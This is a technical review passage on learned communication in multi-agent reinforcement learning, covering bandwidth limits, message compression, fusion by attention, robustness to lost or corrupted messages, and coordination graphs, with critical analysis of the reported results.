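Both methods control only the average communication cost. Farooq and Iqbal first state that the cost must stay within B at all times, but their objective constrains only the expected cost. A team that averages 8 bits per step can send 16 in one step and none in the next, and a radio with a hard limit of 8 bits per step would lose half of the 16.

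Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, set a hard limit on how many messages each agent can send in an episode. Their agents search a three-dimensional maze for a hidden target. Each agent starts with 10 tokens, uses one per message and regains one every 60 steps, so it can send at most 15 messages in 300 steps. A learned gate controls when the agent sends a message, based on features such as the number of tokens left and whether the agent is at a junction or in a dead end. The message limit also limits bits only if each message has a fixed length.

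GVQ also penalizes sending in two other ways. The environment subtracts 0.1 from the team's reward for every message, and the training loss includes a small penalty on the probability of sending.

| Charges on sending | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| In the reward only | 37.1% | 1,245 |
| In the loss only | 36.8% | 1,090 |
| Both | 38.8% | 800 |

Success rose as traffic fell, perhaps because extra messages distracted the receivers. However, the differences between neighbouring rows are small, and the standard deviation between runs is about 2 points.

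### How well GVQ worked

All of GVQ's results come from the search-and-rescue game described earlier. It succeeded slightly more often than full communication (38.8% against 35.2%) and used 800 bits per episode instead of 2,800. Each of the game's four agents sees a 5 × 5 area, 15% of the cells contain moving obstacles, and some of the three to five targets require several agents in sequence.

Another baseline team used the same kind of codebook but sent at random times. It succeeded in only 22.1% of episodes, although it sent 1,400 bits. A team with a fixed schedule reached 26.5% with 850 bits. The timing of messages therefore seems to matter a great deal in this game. With the gate, GVQ's agents sent most when one of them found a target and almost nothing during routine movement.

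The comparison with real-valued messages is less clear, because Farooq and Iqbal do not explain how they counted the bits in those messages. The random sender's 1,400 bits correspond to 350 codes per episode. Full communication sends complete observations, and a 5 × 5 area takes 25 bits even at one bit per cell. If the episodes were of similar length, 350 such messages would take 8,750 bits, over three times the reported total for full communication. Similarly, if the continuous bottleneck's messages contained 64 numbers of 32 bits each, its reported 2,616 bits would cover little more than one message per episode.

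The 2,800 bits reported for full communication are exactly twice the random sender's 1,400. This would be expected if full communication sent messages twice as often and every message was counted as 4 bits. In that case, the 71% saving measures how many fewer messages GVQ sent, and its true saving in bits would be larger. The continuous bottleneck's small saving in this test would also be little guide to how many bits a radio would need to send such messages.

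The advantage in success over full communication is also uncertain. GVQ's networks have 1.4 million parameters, while the full-communication networks have 1.2 million. When Farooq and Iqbal enlarged the full-communication networks to match, the success rate with full communication was 36.1%. The p-value for the remaining difference was 0.048, above the paper's own significance threshold of 0.01. Some of the other statistics do not fit the published averages. For the gain over silence, the paper gives a t-value of 4.82, but the means and standard deviations of eight runs imply about 23. The gain is large enough that most errors of this kind would not erase it.

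GVQ kept most of its performance over an unreliable channel: 85% with 20% packet loss, 78% with errors in bursts, and 85% to 92% with delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds. If these percentages refer to the 38.8% success rate, the team still succeeded in about 33% of episodes with packet loss and about 30% with bursts. There are no corresponding figures for the other methods, so these results do not show that short codes are more robust than long messages.

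### Paying by the bit

With a codebook and a gate, a message costs either log₂ K bits or nothing. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, let the cost vary with the content. They extended an existing technique, differentiable discrete communication learning (DDCL), to numbers of any size and sign. For each number z in a message:

1. The sender and receiver draw the same random offset ε between −δ/2 and δ/2 from a shared seed, where δ is the rounding step.
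2. The sender adds ε to z, rounds to the nearest multiple of δ and transmits the resulting whole number m.
3. The receiver computes δm − ε.

With δ = 1, z = 2.3 and ε = 0.4, the sender rounds z + ε = 2.7 to 3, and the receiver subtracts ε to get 2.6. With ε = −0.2, the sender rounds 2.1 to 2 and the receiver gets 2.2. The error lies between −δ/2 and δ/2 and is statistically independent of z. The receiver therefore gets z plus noise, and gradients can pass through this sum without the straight-through approximation.

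Larger whole numbers need more bits, so training adds a penalty on length, which for each number is

log₂( 2|z|/δ + 1 )

This is 0 bits for z = 0, 1 bit for z = 0.5δ and 3 bits for z = 3.5δ. As with BVME's on-path noise, the sender cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking all its numbers. It can save bits by sending small numbers for common situations and large numbers for rare ones.

Kapoor and colleagues observed this in a small game in which a speaker tells a listener which of six cells on a grid is the goal. The most common goal, which came up 51.5% of the time, took 0.25 bits on average, and the rarest took 15.98. The listener always reached the goal, but the average message took 4.75 bits. The entropy of the goals was 1.81 bits, and a fixed-length code for the six goals would need only 3. Kapoor and colleagues compare their result with a 6-bit code for all 64 cells, although 58 of them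 never contained the goal.

The reported totals also leave out whatever the channel would need to mark where each number ends. A receiver can split a stream of bits into separate numbers without such markers only if the sum of 2 to the power −length over all codewords does not exceed 1. Here, the number zero has length 0 and contributes 1 by itself, so any other codeword takes the sum over the limit.

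In larger tests, the researchers added DDCL to four existing communication methods that send 32-bit numbers. In one task, ten pursuers must all reach the cell of a stationary target. Over five training runs, DDCL cut traffic in this task by a factor of roughly 10 to 25, with no statistically clear change in any method's success. Rounding every number to 4 bits is a simpler alternative. With MAGIC, one of the four methods, rounding used about as many bits as DDCL, but DDCL's success rate was 2.6 times as high. With two others, IC3Net and TarMAC, neither approach was clearly better.

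The largest savings are the hardest to interpret. At a crowded road junction, a general-purpose transformer network with DDCL succeeded just as often as the same network with 32-bit messages, while sending about 180,000 times fewer bits. But the cars may hardly have needed messages at all, and the comparison doesn't include a team without messages to test this.

### When only the start of a message arrives

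So far, a message either arrives whole or not at all. When a link weakens during transmission, a receiver may get only the first part. In the pursuit game, let a be the evader's side and b its vertical direction, each coded as +1 or −1. Pursuer 1 could send the numbers a + b and a − b, from which pursuer 2 can work out both a and b. If only the first number arrives, half the time it is 0, which tells pursuer 2 that a and b differ but not which side the evader is on. Pursuer 2 must then guess, so it chooses the right side in only 75% of cases overall. If pursuer 1 instead sends a first and b second, pursuer 2 learns the side even when only the first number arrives.

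Vindbjerg and colleagues developed a method called AH-VIB to learn such an order. Each message consists of 32 real numbers. The receiver gets the first k and treats the rest as zero. The sender generates the numbers one at a time, using an attention mechanism that lets each number depend on the ones before it.

Generating a message's numbers in sequence lets a later number take account of the noise in the earlier ones, for example by correcting it. An ordinary Gaussian encoder can't do this because it produces all the numbers at once. Vindbjerg and colleagues argue that sequential generation makes the start of a message self-consistent, because no number depends on a later one, but the first k numbers from an ordinary encoder don't depend on later ones either. Neither design by itself puts the most important information first.

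The training loss supplies that incentive:

−Q_full + 0.001 × KL penalty + 0.05 × max(0, Q_full − Q_k)

Q_full is the central critic's estimate of the return with complete messages, and Q_k is its estimate when only the first k numbers remain. If cutting the messages lowers the estimate from −2 to −5, the last term adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 to the loss. Training treats Q_full as a constant in that term, because it could otherwise close the gap by making complete messages worse. It draws a new k for each update. It keeps the whole message one time in ten and 30% on average otherwise, so it almost always keeps the first few numbers.

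The method depends on the critic's estimates because it does not replay the episode with shorter messages. It measures bandwidth as a share of 32 real numbers, so at 10% bandwidth three numbers arrive, which still take 96 bits in the usual 32-bit format.

### What AH-VIB's steadier returns mean

In the inspection task, three agents explore a 50 × 50 grid for 200 steps and scan three rectangular objects. Each method was trained three times with messages of varying length. At 25% bandwidth, AH-VIB averaged a return of −0.2 (standard deviation 0.5), while the encoder that produces all numbers at once averaged −6.2 (standard deviation 21.6). AH-VIB also had the best average and the smallest spread at 10%, where CommNet averaged −1.8 and MADDPG −5.4. CommNet was ahead at 75% and above, averaging −0.1 at both levels, against −0.4 for AH-VIB with complete messages.

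The reward explains why these numbers are so uneven. A team can earn at most about 0.68 in an episode by scanning objects and exploring, because the sensors reach only the objects' outer cells. Each pair of agents within three cells of each other loses 0.5 per step, so a pair that stays together for a whole episode loses 100. An average of −6.2 must therefore come mainly from crowding. AH-VIB's agents kept apart more reliably when they received only a few numbers, but the returns barely measure how well they inspected the objects.

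Vindbjerg and colleagues report a 100% probability, at every bandwidth they tested, that AH-VIB's returns vary less than the all-at-once encoder's. They calculated this by resampling episodes, which does not account for differences between training runs. One bad run out of three could produce most of the spread. MADDPG's averages suggest that differences between runs are large. It scored −5.4 at 10% bandwidth, −13.7 at 75% and −1.1 with complete messages, although receiving more of a message should not normally hurt.

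The experiment also does not show which part of AH-VIB helps. The comparison does not include an all-at-once encoder trained with the same truncation loss, which would separate the effect of the loss from that of generating numbers in order. The bandwidth test also does not include agents that work without messages, and those agents might have learned to keep apart too.

### From 128 bits per step to 4

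Fang and colleagues tested a wider range of bandwidths in their maze. Their bottleneck rewards a message for helping predict the partner's next observation, beyond what the partner could already predict from its own state. During training, they gradually lowered the bandwidth from 128 bits per step to the target so that agents could learn to cooperate before bits became scarce.

| Method | Success at 128 bits per step | Success at 4 bits per step |
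|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' method | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| Full broadcast | 67.6% | 28.6% |

With bandwidth cut to 1/32, the learned messages lost 9 percentage points and full broadcasting lost 39. There is no obvious way to shorten a full broadcast to 4 bits, so how much it lost depends on how the researchers shortened it. The learned system also has its own way of exploring the maze and predicting where partners are, so the two methods differ in more than their messages.

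The reported bit rates are doubtful. The paper equates a message of 16 numbers, at 4 bits per number, with 4 bits per step, but such a message takes 64 bits. The figures would agree if an agent sent one message every 16 steps. If it sent one at every step, the true rate would be 16 times the reported one. The rates are also uncertain because the paper describes agents broadcasting their local map and position whenever they spend a token, and a map of 64 × 64 cells takes 4,096 bits at one bit per cell.

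## Combining the messages an agent receives

When several messages arrive, the receiver has to turn them into one input for its decision, a step called fusion. Suppose pursuer 2 can't see the evader, and two teammates report its position along a corridor. Pursuer 1 puts the evader at 10, with an error variance of 4. Pursuer 3 puts it at 14, with a variance of 1. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the plain average of the reports is 12, with variance

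(4 + 1)/4 = 1.25

This is worse than pursuer 3's report alone. Pursuer 2 can do better by weighting each report by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

(0.25 × 10 + 1 × 14) / (0.25 + 1) = 13.2, with variance 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8

No other weighted average of the two reports has a smaller variance. To use this rule, pursuer 2 has to know how precise each report is and whether their errors are independent.

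### Two reports of one sighting

Now suppose pursuer 1 never saw the evader. It heard pursuer 3's report over a bad radio link, which added an error of variance 3, and passed it on. Its report still has a variance of 4, but 1 of that is pursuer 3's own error, so the two errors have a covariance of 1. The true variance of the estimate 13.2 is then

0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.12

Pursuer 2 calculates a variance of 0.8 when the real one is 1.12, and it would have done better to ignore pursuer 1. This mistake is called double counting. Exact copies make the overconfidence worse. With ten copies of pursuer 3's report, pursuer 2 would calculate a variance of 0.1, although the real variance is still 1.

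The usual fix is to label each report with which agent saw the evader and when. Without labels, a receiver can be safe by using only the most precise report, but it then misses the improvement from 1 to 0.8 that comes from combining reports when they are independent.

Learned messages have no variances or labels unless training happens to produce them. Agents may count the same information twice whenever they base their messages on what they received earlier, as in CommNet and IMAC. In most of the test environments, though, observations are exact, so the receiver's main problem is choosing among messages rather than averaging out errors.

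Averaging also assumes that the messages describe the same quantity. Saha, Speranzon and colleagues (2019), in *A perspective on multi-agent communication for information fusion*, trained two agents to meet at a landmark when one could see only colours and the other only shapes. The learned messages worked as directions to the partner, not as encoded sensor readings. One word sent the partner to the circle and another sent it to the triangle, wherever these were on the map. With four-bit messages, both agents reached the target in 98.9% of episodes. In a related task where the agents only had to find each other, the researchers fed an agent a combination of two words that the agents seldom used. It headed for a point that neither word alone would have sent it to, so adding learned messages together can produce an instruction that no sender gave.

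### Attention with keys and queries

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced CommNet's plain average with learned weights. The exchange has four steps:

1. Each sender i broadcasts a key kᵢ of 16 numbers, which describes whom the message may concern, and a value vᵢ of 32 numbers, which holds the content.
2. At the next time step, each receiver j computes a query qⱼ of 16 numbers from its own hidden state.
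3. The receiver compares its query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

 αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√16) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ/√16)

4. The fused message is the weighted sum cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ.

Pursuer 2's query might have a product of 8 with pursuer 1's key and 0 with the other two keys, one of which is its own. Pursuer 1's value would then get 79% of the weight and the other two values about 11% each. An agent can also attend mostly to its own message, which is useful once it has reached its goal.

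Attention can reproduce precision weighting if each score in the exponent equals the logarithm of the report's precision. The scores for the two evader reports are then −1.39 and 0, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the result is 13.2. But because the weights always add up to 1, ten agreeing reports produce the same fused value as one, so the receiver can't tell that ten independent sightings deserve more confidence. This kind of attention also can't detect copies, since each score depends on only one key and the receiver's query. If a teammate repeats pursuer 3's report, the weight on pursuer 1's report falls from 20% to 11%, whether or not the repeat contains anything new.

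Das and colleagues compared attention with plain averaging and with no messages. The table gives success rates in per cent. On the road junctions, agents exchanged messages once per step.

| Task | No messages | Plain average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents all look for red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Four agents look for different colours | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Four agents look for a fireplace in a 3D house | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
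| Up to 20 cars at four connected junctions | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 |

In the colour-search game, attention matched averaging when all agents needed the same information and beat it by only a few points when their goals differed, with standard errors of about 1 to 3 points. On the junctions, adding a second exchange before each action raised success from 84.6% to 97.1%, a larger gain than attention had given. A second exchange also makes double counting possible, because agents compute the new messages from hidden states that already include what they received in the first.

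In the cleanest test of attention, it replaced the averaging step in IC3Net, a method with gates, and nothing else changed. Ten pursuers looking for a stationary target on a 20 × 20 grid then needed 41.7 steps instead of 52.4, averaged over three training runs.

More recent evidence suggests that the benefit of attention depends on the task. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compares attention with averaging in StarCraft battles where agents pass messages from neighbour to neighbour. On the hardest of three maps, agents using attention won more often however many times they passed messages on. On the other two, attention was better with a single exchange, but averaging did about as well when messages could travel far enough.

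TarMAC's fused message has 32 numbers regardless of team size, so the policy network doesn't need to grow. But the number of scores grows with the square of the number of agents, from 100 for ten agents to 10,000 for a hundred.

Missing messages can distort the combined result. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that both CommNet and TarMAC expect a message from every agent, and its implementation substitutes zeros for an absent one. In TarMAC, a key of zeros gets a score of 0, which still gives the missing message a positive weight. Next to one real message with a score of 2, the missing message gets 12% of the weight and pulls the result towards zero. If the real message scores −2, the missing one gets 88%. Leaving absent senders out of the sum would solve this. A wrong message is harder to deal with, because a sender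 with bad information can still produce a key that matches the query.

### IMAC's bottleneck on the combined message

IMAC's scheduler collects all agents' messages and returns to each agent i a combined message Cᵢ, formed by reweighting them. Wang and colleagues apply a second information bottleneck at this point. It penalises

I(Cᵢ; M₁, …, Mₙ)

which is the information that the combined message retains about all the incoming messages together. As with the senders' penalty, training replaces this quantity with a KL penalty, which is finite only if the scheduler adds noise.

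The senders' penalties discourage redundant messages, but the scheduler's penalty does not. Suppose three pursuers each report the evader's quadrant, which takes 2 bits. The senders' penalties apply to 6 bits in total, while the scheduler's penalty applies only to the 2 bits that its output retains, because three copies contain no more information than one. If two of the pursuers stopped reporting, the senders' total would fall to 2 bits and the scheduler's would stay the same, without lowering the team's return.

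The second bottleneck is useful mainly for messages from the scheduler to the agents, because that link also has limited bandwidth. It can remove content that a particular receiver doesn't need. For example, the quadrant may matter to pursuer 2 but not to a teammate guarding the far exit.

With a central scheduler, each agent makes one upload and one download per step, so a hundred agents need 200 transmissions, compared with 9,900 deliveries if every agent sends to every other. But if the scheduler fails, the whole team loses communication. The method does not treat missing or false messages separately, and it adds noise to good and bad messages alike.

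In a pursuit game with four pursuers and two evaders, Wang and colleagues tested each method's pursuers against evaders trained with five different methods. IMAC's pursuers scored higher than TarMAC's against four of the five, for example 28.9 to 23.5 against TarMAC's evaders. The exception was SchedNet's evaders, against which IMAC's pursuers scored 22.7 and TarMAC's scored 32.5. IMAC differs from TarMAC in its senders as well as its scheduler, and the paper's ablations vary only β and the prior, so the size of the second bottleneck's contribution is unknown.

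### MASIA: one summary for the whole team

TarMAC trains agents to combine messages using only the team's return, and IMAC adds only a compression penalty. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, argue that the return is too weak a signal for training a network to combine many raw messages. Their method, MASIA, also trains this network on two prediction tasks.

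Each agent broadcasts its current observation unchanged and doesn't pass on old reports. A shared encoder applies attention to all the observations and produces one vector z. The result doesn't depend on their order, so the network doesn't have to learn that "pursuer 1 sees the evader and pursuer 3 sees a wall" means the same when the two reports are swapped.

Three losses train the encoder:

- The reconstruction loss ‖g(z) − s‖² measures how well a decoder g can recover the true state s from z. The true state is available only during training.
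- The prediction loss measures how well a second network can predict the next few values of z from the present one and the team's actions.
- The ordinary TD loss measures errors in the value estimates.

Each agent then uses a small focusing network to select what it needs from z. The network outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for every number in z, and the agent multiplies each number by its weight. For example, if z contained the evader's side, its velocity and a lamp's phase in separate positions, pursuer 2 could use weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.02 to keep the first two and almost remove the lamp's phase. Only the TD loss trains the focusing network. The agent computes its action values from the filtered vector and its own observation.

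Guan and colleagues motivate this filter with a test on road junctions, using QMIX without messages. Cars that could see a short distance learned better policies than both cars that could see nothing and cars that could see everything. More information can evidently slow learning even when it is accurate and uses no bandwidth.

The extended version of the paper, *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023), shows how much the fusion step matters when agents learn only from recorded episodes. In one of its tasks, Hallway, each agent sees only its own position in a corridor. In the version below, the agents are split into two groups, and all members of a group must reach the exit at the same moment. The full-communication baseline gives every agent the same messages as MASIA but doesn't use MASIA's method of combining them. Scores are out of 100, and "mixed"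 recordings come mostly from half-trained teams.

| Task and recordings | No messages | Full communication | TarMAC | MASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, expert | 0.4 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Hallway, mixed | 0.0 | 38.6 | 35.6 | 81.9 |
| Medium road junction, expert | 87.9 | 15.8 | 75.5 | 88.6 |
| Medium road junction, mixed | 80.1 | 49.2 | 87.8 | 89.9 |

Agents cannot solve Hallway without messages. With expert recordings, any reasonable way of combining them was enough, and MASIA's advantage appeared only when the recordings were poor. At the road junction, full communication, which leaves messages unfiltered, did far worse than no communication. MASIA avoided this loss, but with expert recordings it scored less than a point above no communication, and its 10-point gain with mixed recordings is smaller than the spread of the results.

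With both prediction tasks removed, agents learned more slowly in Hallway, and some runs on the harder version failed to solve it within 2 million steps. This supports Guan and colleagues' argument that the return alone is a weak training signal for learning to combine messages, at least when rewards are rare.

MASIA saves no bandwidth, since every agent receives all agents' complete observations at every step. The computation in its attention step grows with the square of the number of agents, and Guan and colleagues leave teams of hundreds or thousands to future work. The method also assumes that all messages arrive and are correct.

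### Does rebuilding the state conflict with relevance?

An information bottleneck removes what the task doesn't need from a message, while a reconstruction loss encourages keeping everything that helps describe the state. In the quadrant game, the best message under the bottleneck contains only the 2 bits that locate the evader, whereas the reconstruction loss is lowest when the message contains all 5 bits, including those that describe the scenery.

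In MASIA this does not affect the channel, because reconstruction begins after the messages have arrived. The 3 bits of scenery take up space only in z, and the focusing network can filter them out before the agent acts. If z is wide enough, reconstruction strengthens the training signal and wastes only some capacity.

A narrow z puts the reconstruction loss and the TD loss in conflict. Suppose z has room for one number and the state contains two independent ones: the evader's side, coded as +1 or −1, and a timer, coded as +3 or −3. Storing the side leaves a squared error of 9 for the timer, while storing the timer leaves a squared error of 1 for the side. The reconstruction loss is therefore lower when z stores the timer, even if the timer has no effect on the chase. Variables whose numbers vary more contribute more to this loss, so changing a variable's units can change what the encoder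 keeps. The TD loss pushes the encoder to store the side, and the outcome depends on how the researcher weights the losses.

Guan and colleagues credit the prediction loss with making z compact, but that loss doesn't remove predictable clutter such as the lamp's phase. It also needs to be paired with a loss that makes z informative, because a constant z would be the easiest to predict.

The conflict reaches the channel if reconstruction also influences what agents send.

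### M2I2: rebuilding the state from partial messages

*M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) combines MASIA's reconstruction task with limits on the messages. A network at the sender gives every number in the observation an importance weight. The sender keeps the numbers with the largest weights, multiplies them by those weights and replaces the rest with zeros. If the observation is (0.5, −0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3), the weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and the message has room for three numbers, the sender transmits (0.45, 0, 0.72, 0, 0.15).

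The receiver uses attention to combine these partial observations into a vector z, and passes z and its own observation to its policy. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the complete state from z, much as language and image models are often trained to fill in hidden words or patches. Another network predicts the team's joint action from two successive values of z. Rakelly and colleagues showed for a single agent that a representation trained to predict actions can lose information about things the agent doesn't control, such as the evader's movement, and the reconstruction loss helps keep this information in z.

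The algorithm trains the importance weights in a separate step. It makes a trial update of all the other networks, measures the total loss afterwards, and adjusts the weights so that the trial update would have reduced the loss more. That total includes the reconstruction loss, so the message can include a number that helps describe the state even if it doesn't help the team act. Such a number uses bandwidth that could carry information more relevant to the team's actions.

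This didn't prevent good results in the experiments. Sun and colleagues tested messages containing 80%, 60% and 40% of the observation on StarCraft maps and found that 60% worked best. Keeping the most important 40% worked better than keeping a random 60%. Removing the reconstruction task clearly lowered performance.

The paper's headline comparison divides each method's improvement over a baseline without messages by the share of information it sends. This favours M2I2, since the divisor is 0.6 for M2I2 and 1 for MASIA and TarMAC. Multiplying M2I2's figures by 0.6 recovers the improvements themselves:

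| Improvement over QMIX | TarMAC | MASIA | M2I2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, percentage points | 49.6 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| Predator–prey, units of return | 32.3 | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| StarCraft, percentage points | 19.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 |
| StarCraft maps that need messages, percentage points | 17.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 |

M2I2 performs as well as MASIA on Hallway and predator–prey while sending 40% less, and it outperforms MASIA in StarCraft. The 40% is a reduction in message width, but a real sender would also have to tell the receiver which positions it had left out.

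According to the extended version of *M2I2* (2025), the fused vector has 8 numbers per agent, so it grows from 80 numbers for ten agents to 800 for a hundred, and a trained network works with only one team size. On a StarCraft map with three agents, an episode took 0.45 seconds with M2I2, 0.40 with MASIA, 0.15 with TarMAC and 0.08 with QMIX.

Training on incomplete messages may not help M2I2 when a channel loses data, because its senders select which numbers to leave out, and a failing radio may lose the ones they kept.

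### Training with a model of message loss

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) addresses communication links that fail. A "prior" here is an assumption about when messages get lost, not the reference distribution in a KL penalty. For every pair of agents, the model sets a link status of 1 if the message arrives intact and 0 if it doesn't. The status can be random or depend on the distance between the agents. The receiver multiplies each message by its link status, so a lost message becomes a row of zeros.

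The way agents combine messages stays the same, but the training reward changes. In the pursuit task, the new reward is

r + 0.01 × (dependence on intact messages) − 0.001 × (dependence on lossy messages)

where dependence is an estimate of the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action, summed over all pairs of agents. The method uses a lower bound for intact messages and an upper bound for lossy ones. The aim is to make agents follow messages they can trust and ignore the rest.

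The bonus also rewards useless dependence, such as pursuer 2 choosing its direction by the colour of the tile under pursuer 1. Giving the bonus a small weight of 0.01 limits this risk.

The penalty for lossy messages is harder to understand. A row of zeros contains no information, so a receiver's action can't depend on it. If the estimate instead uses the message as the sender wrote it, any dependence must come from something else, such as both agents seeing the same evader. Yet the penalty accounted for most of the improvement in the ablation. The average reward was 70.3 with neither term, 81.3 with only the bonus, 120.5 with only the penalty and 134.7 with both.

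The main pursuit test has three slow pursuers, one evader and episodes of 25 steps. All methods build on MADDPG, and the table gives average rewards over 100 test episodes.

| Channel during the test | No messages | Messages, no losses in training | Random 20% loss in training | Changed reward and 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 5.2 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 134.7 |
| Heavy losses in bursts | 6.0 | 54.4 | 69.8 | 131.4 |
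| Heavy losses by distance | 71.2 | 1.5 | 68.7 | 138.0 |

Agents that received every message during training did very badly when most messages were lost. Randomly dropping 20% of the training messages was enough to prevent this, and the results in the table support this simple precaution.

The case for the changed reward is weaker. The team without messages scored 5.2 with a perfect channel and 71.2 with a very bad one, although a channel it never uses can't affect it. Something besides message loss must have differed between the tests. The researchers also trained each method with a single random seed, so a lucky training run could explain a large difference. The team with the changed reward scored about the same whether nearly all its messages arrived or very few did, which could mean either that it copes well with lost messages or that it learned to do without them.

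With more pursuers, the advantage under a perfect channel disappeared. Six pursuers scored 131.8 with the changed reward and 138.5 with ordinary training, while nine scored 78.2 and 83.4 respectively. When distance caused heavy message loss, the changed reward still did far better, with six pursuers scoring 122.1 compared with 3.8 under ordinary training. The number of pairs in the reward grows from 6 for three pursuers to 72 for nine, and the researchers had to halve the training batches for the larger teams to fit them into memory. The method adds no overhead after training.

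Training with a more accurate model of the channel helped further. In one task, three agents spread out over landmarks and were tested with a medium level of distance-dependent message loss. Their average reward rose from −127.6 when messages were lost at random in training to −98.0 when the losses in training matched those in the test.

### Giving unfamiliar messages more weight

A message that arrives corrupted is a different problem, because the receiver may not detect the error. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Herm, a method that spreads each fact over a long vector, typically of 128 or 256 numbers, so that noise in some of them does little damage. This is the opposite of compression, since it uses extra numbers to protect the message.

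Herm's receivers are also designed to reduce redundancy. Each receiver measures how similar a teammate's observation is to its own, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gives less similar observations more weight. If one teammate's observation has a similarity of 0.8 and another's has 0, they get 31% and 69% of the weight. For messages about recent actions, receivers instead give more weight to teammates with similar observations, on the theory that teammates in similar situations are easier to coordinate with. Removing the similarity weights severely reduced performance.

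This rule discounts what the receiver already knows, but not what two teammates both report. If pursuers 1 and 3 describe the same sighting and pursuer 2 has seen nothing like it, both messages get a high weight. Corruption can also increase a message's weight, because pure noise has a similarity near 0 to what the receiver has seen.

Herm nevertheless did well in tests where an attacker altered every message in the direction that most disturbed the receiver's policy. In Hallway with four agents, the strongest one-step attack reduced Herm's success rate from 100% to 92.7%. It reduced the success rate of CroMAC, an earlier method designed for robustness, from 99.3% to 0%. Herm was much less robust in StarCraft. On one map, the same attack reduced its win rate from 67.2% to 18.6%, only slightly above the best alternative's 15.1%.

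## Choosing which links carry information

Attention can give a message almost no weight, but by then the message has already used the channel. To avoid sending such messages, the team has to decide beforehand which agents send to which. A coordination graph represents this decision, with agents as nodes and a link between each pair that may exchange messages.

Coordination graphs originally described how agents' actions interact. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced DICG, gives the standard form. The team's value has one term for each agent and one for each linked pair:

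Q(s, a) = Σ fᵢ(aᵢ | s) + Σ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ | s)

In the pursuit game, fᵢⱼ would be high when two pursuers approach the evader from opposite sides. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) learned these pairwise terms with neural networks, and linking every pair worked best in all its experiments. A sparse graph is therefore not better in itself, but it can be useful because the number of links in a full graph grows with the square of the team size and irrelevant messages can do harm. DICG and many later methods drop the pairwise terms and use the links to pass learned vectors between agents.

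### One round of message passing

Each agent i starts with a vector hᵢ, computed from its observation. In one round of message passing it adds up its own vector and its neighbours', each multiplied by the weight of the link, and transforms the result:

new hᵢ = φ( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ hⱼ W )

Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from j to i and is zero if there is no link. W is a learned matrix, and φ is a simple nonlinear function.

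Suppose three pursuers stand in a line, with links between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. Only pursuer 1 sees the evader, so it starts with the number 1 and the others with 0. If we leave out W and φ, and each pursuer averages its own number with its neighbours', the sighting spreads like this:

| | Pursuer 1 | Pursuer 2 | Pursuer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
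| After two rounds | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Pursuer 3 receives nothing until the second round, and then only a weak signal. Wittner describes this as the main trade-off of sparse graphs, which reduce computation but can delay information from distant agents. Adding rounds doesn't fully solve the problem. In this example, all three numbers approach 0.29, so after many rounds no pursuer can tell which of them saw the evader.

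### Charging for links and for content

*Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020) extended the bottleneck to networks of this kind. The input D now includes the agents' features and the original links, and the aim is to keep only what predicts the target Y. Charalambous and colleagues describe the multi-agent version as a local bottleneck, in which each agent compresses what it knows and what its neighbours send.

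Let Z_A be the links the team chooses to use and Z_X the vectors it sends over them. The chain rule of mutual information splits the total in two:

I(D; Z_A, Z_X) = I(D; Z_A) + I(D; Z_X | Z_A)

The first term is the information in the choice of links, and the second is the information in the message content, given which links are open.

For example, suppose pursuer 1 sees the evader half the time, in one of four equally likely quadrants. It opens its link to pursuer 2 only when it sees the evader, and then sends the quadrant. The link's state, open or closed, carries 1 bit. The message carries 2 bits when the link is open and none when it is closed, or 1 bit on average. The total is 2 bits, which is also the entropy of what pursuer 1 observes.

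The split is exact, but the link term doesn't measure how many links are open. If pursuer 1 kept its link open at every step, the link's state would carry no information and I(D; Z_A) would be zero. A method cuts links because of the prior in the KL penalty. If the prior opens each link half the time, the penalty is 0.69 nats for a link that is always open or always closed. If the prior opens each link only 10% of the time, the penalty is 2.30 nats for a link that is always open and 0.11 for one that is always closed.

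### CGIBNet and MAGI

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *CGIBNet*, put separate prices on links and content. Their method, also called CGIBNet, aims to

minimise (task loss) + β_S × (link penalty) + β_X × (content penalty)

with β_S = 0.1 and β_X = 0.001 in most tests. A small network computes the probability of each link from the two agents' features. The link prior is the even one, so the penalty pulls every link towards being open half the time. In the main tests, CGIBNet never cut more than 45% of the links.

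The hardest of its traffic tests has 16 cars at a junction, and each message contains five numbers. The table gives average rewards over five runs, where closer to zero is better. For the last column, the researchers removed the least important numbers until a quarter of the full message traffic remained.

| Method | Links cut | Reward | Reward with 75% less traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDQ | 0% | −2,530 | −2,872 |
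| G2A (attention that can close links) | 19% | −1,108 | −2,857 |
| SchedNet combined with IMAC | 27% | −1,484 | −1,774 |
| CGIBNet | 28% | −1,196 | −1,289 |

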